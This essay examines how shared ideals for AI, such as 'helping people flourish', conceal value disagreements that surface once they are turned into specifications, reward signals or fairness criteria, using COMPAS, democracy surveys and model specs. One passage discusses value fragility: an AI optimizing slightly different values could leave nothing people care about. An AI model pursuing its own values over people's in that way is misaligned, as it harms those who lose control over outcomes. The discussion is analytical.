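# Hidden disagreement in shared ideals for AI: what surfaces when values are written down

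## What a shared ideal is and what writing it down requires

A shared ideal is a goal or principle that all members of a group endorse in general words, such as "AI should benefit everyone". Before a phrase like that can be built into an AI system, someone has to turn it into a rule, score or procedure definite enough to apply or compute. During this step, known as operationalization, people who agreed on the phrase may discover that they wanted different things.

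Suppose three colleagues, Ruth, Daniel and Ines, all want an AI that "reduces suffering and helps people flourish". They have used the phrase for a year without arguing about it. Then a hospital asks whether the AI should override a patient's informed refusal of a treatment that would prevent months of pain. Daniel would override the refusal if the pain is bad enough, but Ruth and Ines would not. Later someone asks whether the AI should, if it could, create new beings who would lead happy lives. Ines says yes, while Ruth and Daniel say no, so Daniel and Ines disagree on both questions.

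A latent disagreement is a difference in values that stays hidden while the ideal is general. The colleagues may have had two such disagreements all along.

General words easily hide such differences. In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues made this point about "alignment", the usual name for the effort to make AI act as people want. They treat the word as an empty signifier, a concept from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier has no fixed referent, so it can unite different groups behind an aim that sounds universal while each group gives it its own meaning. Researchers have taken alignment to mean conformity with people's standards, wants, intentions, stated preferences, or the preferences they would have under ideal conditions. On this view, the word can unite these researchers only while it stays abstract. Training a model takes measurable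 data, so somebody has to choose people to rate its answers and write guidelines for them, which means deciding whose values to use.

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Writers often leave the meaning of "human preferences" to intuition as well, so some of the apparent agreement that AI should follow human preferences is merely verbal, as Dale and Saad (2024) observe in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

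"Empty" is too strong, though. Kirk and colleagues themselves expect people to differ less at the extremes than at the margins. Human rights declarations, for example, agree on a right to life but remain vague about abortion. People who rate AI answers probably take it for granted that a model should not set out to harm anyone, even if no guideline mentions it. Ruth, Daniel and Ines would agree that their AI should relieve the pain of a patient who asks for relief. Their phrase rules out a great deal, but it doesn't settle cases where relieving suffering conflicts with respecting a person's wishes, or where nobody has decided who counts as "people".

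### Three forms an ideal can take in an AI system

The colleagues could write their ideal down. A specification, also called a constitution or model spec, is a document that lays out how an AI model should behave. Theirs might contain the sentence "Respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment", and Daniel would have to accept it or argue for an exception. But writing an ideal down does not always expose disagreement. Kirk and colleagues point to an early Anthropic constitution that included an instruction to identify everything "harmful, unethical, or socially biased" in an answer but did not define those terms. Three people could sign such a text while each expecting something different from it, and the model would then have to interpret it.

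They could also judge examples instead of writing a rule. A reward signal is the number that training pushes a model to increase. Developers often get it from a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the standard theory behind this practice, which holds that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and an AI serving many people should do the same for their aggregate preferences. If the colleagues compare two answers about the reluctant patient, the one that respects the refusal wins by two votes to one. The tally doesn't record why Ruth and Ines voted for it or how strongly Daniel objected.

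An extrapolation procedure is a method for working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition of 2004, under which a superintelligent AI would act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated selves would share. This would appeal to the three colleagues because they could build the system without first settling their dispute. But they would have to define how the extrapolated selves are improved. Dale and Saad mention full information and procedural rationality as candidates, and they note that a procedure could start from the preferences of all moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally) instead of only those of humans. Ruth and Ines could disagree about that starting point for much the same reason they disagree about creating happy beings.

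Whichever form a group picks, it can hide a disagreement even from itself. Kirk and colleagues separate two decisions in making training data. One is whether to ask raters about something broad ("which answer is better?") or about named traits such as honesty. The other is whether to prescribe a definition or let each rater supply one. Google gave the raters for its LaMDA chatbot detailed guidelines, which defined safety by objectives derived from the company's AI principles. Anthropic, in early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, mostly let its crowdworkers interpret those two words themselves. When the definition is prescribed, a rater who disagrees with it looks like one who misread the instructions, so the difference in values appears in the data as an error. An open definition keeps the difference visible in the individual ratings, but averaging them hides it.

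### Facts, words, weights and ends

Some disagreements that surface at this stage are about what will happen rather than about values. Ruth and Daniel may disagree over the patient only because they expect different outcomes. Daniel thinks it 90 per cent likely that the patient will later be glad of the treatment, and Ruth thinks it 40 per cent likely. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of gap divergence and measures it as the distance between two people's probabilities for the same statement, here |0.9 − 0.4| = 0.5. A follow-up study of patients who had once refused and later received treatment could narrow the gap without changing either colleague's values.

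They may also mean different things by the same word. Ruth might call a refusal informed once a doctor has explained the risks, while Daniel also requires that the patient has understood them and is not severely depressed. If they drop the word and describe individual cases, they may find that they agree on how to treat each patient. Oktar and colleagues use early astronomy to show how long a difference in concepts can go unnoticed. Earth-centred and sun-centred models gave similar predictions of where the planets would appear, so two astronomers could give the same answers while picturing different universes. One question is enough to detect a difference in probabilities, but detecting a difference in concepts requires comparing answers over a range of cases.

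People rarely make that comparison because they assume it would reveal no differences. Marti and colleagues, whose 2023 results Oktar and colleagues summarize, collected similarity judgements for words about common animals and politicians. They estimated that between 10 and 30 variants of an ordinary concept exist in the population, yet participants wrongly believed that others shared their own. The study did not cover moral words, but the meaning of "flourish" probably varies at least as much as that of an animal's name.

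Even if Ruth and Daniel agree on the likely outcome and on what "informed" means, they can still disagree about how much weight to give one good against another. Let *s* be the suffering that the treatment would prevent and *a* the harm done by overriding the patient's choice, on scales that both accept. Each favours overriding when *s* > *k* × *a*, but *k* is 2 for Daniel and 10 for Ruth. If *a* is 1, both would respect the patient's choice when *s* is 1 and override it when *s* is 20. They disagree only when *s* is between 2 and 10. A team that sees only mild and extreme cases could work together for years without learning that its members use different values of *k*.

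The disagreement over new happy beings is more fundamental, because it concerns what matters in itself. Ines counts the happiness of a being who would otherwise never exist as a gain, while Ruth thinks an action can be good only for those who exist or will exist anyway. This differs in practice from a disagreement about weighting, even though Ruth's view could be written as giving zero weight to a good that Ines recognizes. Enough pain would lead Ruth to override a refusal, but no number of new happy beings would lead Ruth to give up anything for their sake.

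Only disagreements about how to weigh competing goods and about what matters in itself are disagreements in values. The natural way to isolate them is to give everyone the same facts, replace each disputed word with a description, and see what disagreement remains. What remains may still be a disagreement about facts, because, as Oktar and colleagues point out, the same evidence can rationally push people further apart when they begin with different pictures of the problem. For example, stars look the same size all year round. People who believed the earth was at the centre took this as confirmation, since the stars would then always be equally distant, while people who believed the sun was at the centre took it as a sign that the stars were very far away.

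### A dispute over how to measure capability

A recent exchange between two leading AI developers shows how much people can argue before they get to values. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, rests on an ideal that few would reject, that AI should empower people and leave them in charge of what comes next. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity.

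Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The developer splits a text into *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token. The average of −log *p* over all the tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki holds that current models' intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, when they learn to predict a very large body of text, so a measure of prediction tracks the source of new abilities.

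Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the aim, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them. First, loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards them for doing tasks well. Second, developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, capping only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

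Much of this disagreement is about facts, some of which are known. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at constant perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. People who want a slowdown and people who doubt this cap can both accept that estimate.

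Other parts of the dispute concern what the words mean. Perplexity per token depends on how a company splits text into tokens, as Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If a passage carries a total surprise of 30 units, the average is 3 per token when it is split into 10 tokens and 2 when it is split into 15. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. It is also unclear what counts as "gaming" the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Everyone would call that cheating, but it is much less obvious whether a company cheats when it changes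 its tokens or trains for a goal other than predicting the next token. The three still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

None of these objections is to the aim itself. Even people who agreed on every measurement could disagree about the hardest choice, which is where to limit AI. OpenAI presents human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Anyone who sets the first limit must therefore weigh benefits such as new treatments for disease against the risk of losing control. Altman and Brockman did not name a first limit, and by Constantin's account they left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

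### Two questions

Making an ideal precise may reveal a disagreement that was already there, or it may help create one. Ines may have believed for years that new happy lives make the world better, in which case the colleagues agreed less than they thought. But Ines may also have had no view until someone asked, and might have answered differently if the question had been worded differently.

The other question is whether reflection would remove the disagreement. Evidence can in principle settle what will happen to the patient, and people can work out what "informed" means if they take enough time. It is much less clear that Ruth and Ines would agree about happy beings who do not yet exist, even with all the facts and unlimited time to think. If they did agree, an extrapolation procedure could act on their shared view, but otherwise its designer would have to decide what it does with two answers.

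## How one ideal can conceal several incompatible values

Ruth, Daniel and Ines used their phrase for a year before they noticed that they wanted different things. A disagreement can stay hidden that long because a word in the ideal has several readings, because the ideal combines aims that have never yet conflicted, or because people have compared their judgements only on ordinary cases. A better definition would help if the word is ambiguous, but it would do much less for people who agree on every definition and then find that their aims conflict.

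### One word, several readings

Many disputes over words end as soon as somebody notices the ambiguity. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) argued that disputes over "art", "democracy" and "social justice" do not end this way. People who agree on how to settle whether a picture is painted in oils may not agree on how to settle whether it is a work of art. Even when they see that different schools of critics use the word "art" for different purposes, each school goes on insisting that its own use is the proper one and gives respectable arguments for it. Gallie called concepts of this kind essentially contested.

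His main example is an imaginary sport. Teams bowl at something like skittles, but there are no scores or judges, and the champions are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team values each quality to some degree, but they rank the qualities differently. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over everyone else. They all mean the same thing by "champions", but no general rule could decide which team deserves the title.

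On Gallie's account, an essentially contested concept expresses approval of some achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and what counts as achieving it may change unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the word know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use. Democracy fits this description. It can mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching political office, or that citizens take a continuous part in politics. People who value all three will agree about a country that has all or none of them, but they will disagree about one that holds regular elections while its population takes no interest in politics the rest of the time.

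Gallie added two conditions to answer the objection that such people are using one word for two concepts, and should stop arguing and use two words. The rival users must all trace their use to an example whose authority they accept, as many political movements do with the French Revolution. It must also be plausible that their competition sustains or improves on the original achievement.

"Helping people flourish" meets some of these conditions better than others. It expresses approval, and flourishing has many parts that people rank differently. But the three colleagues did not know that their uses conflicted, whereas the parties to Gallie's disputes do. It is also hard to name an example that the colleagues were all trying to follow, since there is no earlier AI that everyone accepts as a model of helping people flourish. Without a shared example, Gallie's test doesn't show whether they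 are disputing one concept or have confused two.

If Gallie is right, more argument need not bring agreement, though an individual can have good reason to change sides. In his example of rival teams, a wavering supporter of one team may see another play especially well and realize what its style can achieve. The same performance may impress a third team's supporters without converting them, and they need not be irrational, because they started from a different ranking. Gallie hoped that people who recognize a concept as contested would argue better, since they would treat rival uses as a lasting source of criticism. But he also recognized that people who lose hope of persuading their opponents might decide to crush them.

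Other philosophers describe the same situation in terms of a concept and its conceptions. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in drawing this distinction. People with different conceptions of justice can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons when they assign basic rights and duties, and that just rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree because each interprets "arbitrary" and "proper" in their own way. Someone who thinks inherited wealth is an arbitrary advantage and someone who thinks it is a legitimate gift can both accept the statement. Rawls remarked that the distinction between concept and conceptions settles no important questions.

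A group can leave an ideal general on purpose. Ronald Dworkin gave the standard illustration in a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books. A father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to cases he never thought of. If they later convince him that something he considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. The father has appealed to the concept of fairness, but he would have laid down a particular conception of it if he had told them to decide hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism.

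Dworkin distinguishes an instruction to be fair from an instruction to follow a particular theory of fairness. In his view, adding detail to the first replaces it with somebody's theory rather than making it more precise. He read the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment in the United States Constitution this way. The people who adopted it accepted the death penalty, but he thought this did not settle whether the death penalty is cruel, because they had told later courts to avoid cruelty rather than to avoid whatever they themselves thought cruel.

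An agreement on a concept is therefore a real agreement, and may be wise. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever applies the concept, because they have to choose a conception to decide anything. Just as the father in Dworkin's story trusts his children to choose, Ruth would need to trust the person or system that decides what flourishing means for the patient who refuses treatment.

### Democratic principles in two American cities

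In the 1950s many political theorists held that a democracy can survive only if its citizens agree on fundamentals. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested how far Americans agreed on them. Interviewers read five general statements to a random sample of one per cent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. The statements were that democracy is the best form of government, that officials should be chosen by majority vote, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions, and that the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent of the voters agreed with each statement.

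The interviewers also read out ten specific statements, which Prothro and Grigg had worded so that anyone who accepted the general principles ought to give a particular answer. For example, someone who wants every citizen to have an equal chance to influence policy should reject the statement that only well-informed people may vote in a city referendum. Agreement did not reach 90 per cent on any of the ten, in either city or in the two combined. On six, between 25 and 75 per cent agreed in both cities, which is closer to an even split than to unanimity. These were about voting by the well-informed, bloc voting by doctors, a speech against religion, and whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech, run for mayor or take office after winning. Voters in Tallahassee were also divided over whether a Black person should be allowed to run for mayor or take office. On four statements in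 Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee, most voters gave the answer that contradicted the principles.

Even highly educated voters reached 90 per cent agreement on only three statements in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee. The choice of cities should have made agreement more likely, because both were university towns with many educated voters, and educated voters gave the more democratic answer to every statement.

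Some of the conflict was between views held by the same voter. Among the highly educated, 75.8 per cent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 per cent in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on spending taxes. If 95 per cent of the Ann Arbor group also accepted that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, in line with the sample as a whole, then at least 71 per cent of them accepted two conflicting statements (0.95 + 0.758 − 1 = 0.708). These voters agreed with one another on both statements, so a survey that looked only for differences between people would have missed the conflict.

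Their answers have several possible explanations. Some may have taken "every citizen" to mean every citizen with a stake in the decision. Others may have fully accepted the principle but thought that fairness to taxpayers outweighed it. Those who would bar an elected Communist may have expected that such a mayor would never allow another election. Prothro and Grigg suspected that voters who denied free speech to Communists were reacting to Communism and had nothing against free speech. Some people may have had no real opinion on the general statements and agreed with them because they sounded right. The survey recorded only the answers, so it doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

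Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, set out to cast doubt on the theoretical and empirical soundness of the study and of a similar one by Herbert McClosky. Two university towns in the years of segregation and the Cold War are a narrow basis for a claim about democracies, and Americans would answer several of the ten statements differently now. But the gap between a principle and its applications is likely to last, because people can say that minorities should be free to criticize without picturing a particular minority or deciding what to give up for it.

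People's answers may also differ from what they do. In Tallahassee, 42.0 per cent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but a Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier and white residents had made no effort to stop the campaign. Prothro and Grigg concluded that democracy rests more on habit, and on the apathy of people with undemocratic opinions, than on agreement about principles. Later research suggests that people also fail to act on democratic opinions. Matt Graham, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding*, found that voters do little to punish politicians who violate democratic principles.

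### Trade-offs that nobody has yet had to make

People can define every term in an ideal exactly and still find that its requirements are incompatible. The best-studied case is a dispute over COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe developed to help American courts judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, and a court can treat everyone above some cutoff as high-risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the dispute and the arithmetic behind it.

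Journalists at ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the score was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of each group's high-risk defendants went on to reoffend. Both sides described the same records accurately.

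Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no rating performs in a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that goes on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but were rated high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but were rated low-risk.

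Northpointe wanted equal PPV, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. ProPublica looked for equal FPR and equal FNR, or error rate balance.

To see how the quantities are related, take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the rating catches *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so the number of false positives is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

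FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The size of the group cancels out. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ. The table shows the calculation for two groups of 2,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
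| Base rate *p* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 700 | 280 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 875 | 350 |
| People wrongly rated high-risk | 175 | 70 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as someone in group B who will not. A court could lower group A's rate to group B's 4.4 per cent, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If the court keeps the PPV (the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend) at 80 per cent, the rating will identify only 17.5 per cent of the reoffenders in group A, against 70 per cent in group B. If the rating still identifies 70 per cent in both groups, the PPV in group A rises to 94 per cent, and a judge will need to know a defendant's group to interpret a "high-risk"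 rating.

In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With these figures, the formula gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even if PPV and FNR are equal for both groups. The actual gap was wider because FNR was lower for Black defendants, which raises their false positive rate further.

How much the gap in false positive rates matters depends on what a high-risk rating leads to. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a harsher penalty to everyone rated high-risk. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, those in group A serve 12 × (0.175 − 0.044), or about 1.6 months, more on average than those in group B. But some agencies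 use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. In that case, a false positive may benefit the person who receives it, and people in group A who would not have reoffended are more likely to receive one.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that state a probability. It sets three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent chance of reoffending do reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The other two are that the average score of reoffenders, *y*, is the same in both groups, and that the average score of non-reoffenders, *x*, is too. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the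 same in both groups, the base rates must be as well, unless the score is always right, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.

The conflict therefore disappears when the groups have equal base rates or when prediction is perfect. For a simple high-risk rating, it is enough that nobody is wrongly rated high-risk, since PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. They did not conclude which condition to give up, and their result applies to human judges as well as software.

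### Replies to the fairness theorems

Later research strengthened these results. Lists of criteria in the style of *Fairness and Machine Learning* usually add demographic parity, which requires that the same share of each group be rated high-risk. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarizes work by Barocas and colleagues showing that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. It also extends the analysis from particular combinations to every finite checklist of fairness criteria. A group that tries to define "fair" by adding requirements until nobody objects will therefore probably end up with a list that no useful score can satisfy.

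Other replies concern how large the conflict is in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups and found many models that came close to meeting supposedly incompatible criteria. The formula makes this plausible when base rates are similar. With base rates of 50 and 45 per cent, and the same PPV and FNR as in the table, the false positive rates are 17.5 and 14.3 per cent. Many people could accept that gap, but fewer would accept one between 17.5 and 4.4 per cent. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with 20,000 people and base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff. A separate cutoff for each group could equalize them, but would treat people with the same score differently.

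Base rates may also not be fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies people who decide whether to obey a rule partly by how it will classify them. In that setting, predictive parity and error rate balance can hold together even when the groups face quite different costs. The formula still applies, so a rule that produces any false positives can satisfy both criteria only by making the two groups' base rates equal. People on both sides of the fairness dispute could support such a policy, though it is little help to a judge who must decide a case today.

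The criteria themselves are open to doubt. A defendant belongs to many groups at once, by age, neighbourhood and past record as well as race, and the share who reoffend differs from group to group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses it to question what anyone can learn about an individual from a calibrated score, but maintains that group averages matter to treating individuals fairly. Someone persuaded by this might think that Northpointe had shown less than it seemed to, but the criteria would still conflict.

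*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a definition of fairness for each use, rather than one for everything. A missed case is the main danger in a screening test that leads only to a second look, so equal false negative rates may matter most there. Detaining someone who would not have offended is a grave wrong, which favours equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient's score needs the scores to be calibrated. Supporters of ProPublica and of Northpointe could accept all of this and find that they disagree about much less than they supposed, though they would still disagree about a risk score that courts use for several purposes at once.

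Part of the remaining disagreement may be about facts. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, since that is what the records contain. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ more than actual behaviour does. But even with perfect records, people could still disagree about values. One person may care most that innocent people in both groups run the same risk of being treated as dangerous, while another cares most that a rating means the same thing for both groups.

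Before anyone did the arithmetic, these two might both have said, and meant, that a fair score should meet both requirements. They had not ranked the requirements because they had never needed to, so it would be odd to say they had disagreed all along. Ruth and Daniel may have been in the same position before they heard of the patient. Relieving pain and respecting a person's wishes go together whenever the person wants relief, so neither colleague had any reason to decide which comes first. Making an ideal precise can therefore create a disagreement by forcing people to make a choice, which they then make differently.

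### Agreement confined to familiar cases

People can also agree on nearly every case they have seen and disagree sharply about cases they have not. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) starts from the fact that correlated measurements diverge in the tails, the extreme ends of their ranges. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip in a large crowd probably doesn't have the strongest arms. Similarly, the best reader in a school is probably not the best writer.

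Alexander applies this to happiness, which covers life satisfaction, positive emotions and a sense of meaning, among other things. These usually rise and fall together, so people can call someone happy without saying which they mean. But someone who thinks mainly of life satisfaction may pick a different person as the happiest of all than someone who thinks mainly of positive emotions. Alexander then extends the point to morality, where theories with similar implications for ordinary life can have very different implications for a world that someone has pushed to one extreme.

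To see how much people would lose by this, suppose Daniel and Ruth each score every option by their own values. The two sets of scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Daniel scores an option at *d*, Ruth scores it at 0.9*d* on average. So if Daniel picks the best of *n* options by his values, and its expected score is *m*, its expected score by Ruth's values is 0.9*m*. Ruth's own pick would have an expected score of *m* by her values, so she loses 0.1*m* on average.

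With 100 options, *m* is about 2.51 and Ruth loses 0.25. With a million, *m* is about 4.86 and she loses 0.49. Ruth's loss grows as the number of options grows, and the chance that both people would pick the same option slowly shrinks. But however many options there are, Ruth still gets 90 per cent of the possible gain over an option chosen at random. With a million options, two people in this position would usually disagree about which is best, but each would still be very pleased with the other's choice.

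Ruth's and Daniel's favorite options can therefore differ without much loss to Ruth, as long as the correlation stays the same. In this model, the share of the gain that Ruth keeps equals the correlation. She would lose nearly all of the gain only if the correlation fell to about zero among the options Daniel actually chooses from, and agreement about familiar options doesn't guarantee that this won't happen.

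Suppose new technology adds a thousand options to the million. Daniel's scores for these are spread three times as widely as before, and Ruth's scores for them are unrelated to his. The best new option will score about 9.7 by Daniel's values, twice as much as the best familiar one, so he will choose it. Its expected score by Ruth's values is 0, no better than a random pick. Yet the correlation between their scores across all 1,001,000 options is still about 0.9, so anyone who checked their agreement by sampling options at random would almost certainly have missed the problem.

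Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, argues that human value is fragile. On this view, if a superintelligent AI steered the future by values even slightly different from people's, the result might contain almost nothing people care about. The same reasoning could apply to differences between two people's values. It assumes that values favoring similar outcomes in familiar situations would favor very different ones in unfamiliar situations, and there are good arguments on both sides.

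One reason to accept the premise is that strong optimization can remove the causes of the correlations people rely on. Pleasure and meaning go together in ordinary lives largely because people get both from friends, children and work. A device that produced intense pleasure directly would provide pleasure without meaning, and someone who wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible would have strong reason to look for it. Similarly, an agent that wanted as many happy minds as possible could use any land, energy or material to make more of them, including what existing people live on. It would not protect things its values leave out, and the more thoroughly it pursued those values, the fewer of these things would survive by accident.

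The usual examples of fragility, however, involve values that differ greatly from human ones, rather than slightly. A standard one is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which shares no values with humans. Ruin is a much less obvious result if an AI tries to be honest and helpful but has a somewhat odd idea of helpfulness, or if a person who measures welfare by pleasure shapes the future for people who measure it by satisfied preferences. An agent might also settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, although it would need some reason to accept less by its own values.

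Some values are also easy to satisfy. A person whose main concern is to prevent suffering could accept almost any future without it, including one that others would find empty. If Ruth mostly wants existing people to live long, healthy lives, that might take a tiny fraction of an advanced civilization's resources. Ines could use the rest to create new happy beings, and both would have nearly everything they want.

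The kind of difference between two people's values may matter more than its size. Suppose two people must divide a fixed stock of resources between existing people and new happy beings, and that each unit spent on either group does as much good as the last. One gives existing people a weight of 0.51 and new beings 0.49, and the other reverses the weights. Each would spend everything on the group they favour, so their plans have nothing in common. But each values the other's plan at 0.49 and their own at 0.51, so the other's plan is worth 96 per cent as much to them. Ruth, however, gives new beings no weight, so a plan that spent everything on them would be worth nothing to her.

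Whether Ines would choose such a plan depends on how much Ines cares about existing people and on whether each further unit of resources does less good than the last. If every unit does the same amount of good, a weight of 1 per cent on existing people would not lead Ines to spend anything on them. If the good done grows with the logarithm of the resources, the same weight leads Ines to set aside exactly 1 per cent for them, which could mean that Ruth loses very little instead of everything.

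## Disagreement in written rules for AI behaviour

A group that writes down its ideal has to decide cases it could previously leave open. Even if Ruth, Daniel and Ines all signed their rule about a competent adult's refusal of treatment, they would still have to specify who counts as competent, who may override the rule, and what their AI should do when the rule conflicts with another one. Companies that write specifications for AI models face the same choices on a much larger scale.

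OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, opens with the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, an aim few people would oppose. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that this is the company's own goal, and that its models should instead follow a chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result.

The chain has five levels. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. The company's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines are at the bottom, and the model can set them aside when the context calls for it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tells a model to answer only with a single haiku. A user then asks for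 three romantic haikus to choose from. The model should write one, because the developer outranks the user.

A ranking like this determines whose instruction takes priority, so people can accept it without agreeing on which answer is best. But it still contains value judgements. In the October 2025 version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. If Daniel thinks inaction is sometimes worse than acting, he would object to this rule.

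Dozens of OpenAI's staff have contributed text to the spec, and anyone at the company can propose changes. Many of the rules come with short examples of hard cases. "Be honest" needs such examples because, as OpenAI points out, it is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. Honesty can conflict with warmth, for instance, and OpenAI decided that the assistant should be polite but tell no white lies. If a user admits to cheating and asks whether their girlfriend will ever forgive them, the assistant may not reply that she surely will, although many people who think of themselves as honest would say that to a friend.

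### From a sentence to a training signal

A written rule changes a model's behaviour only after somebody uses it in training. One way to do this is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues applied a version of it to a small model in *Beyond Preferences* (2026). They first had a model answer 2,000 prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers. It criticized each answer using a principle picked at random from the constitution, then wrote a revised answer for the small model to learn from. The small model then produced two answers to each of 4,000 prompts. Another model chose the answer that better fitted a randomly picked principle, and the researchers used these choices for a second round of training.

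One of the principles was that the model should act "impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards". People could argue for a long time about what that requires, but under the constitution that contained it, the judging model made a choice in all but 24 of the 4,000 cases. The training data include those choices but don't show which ones a person might have disputed.

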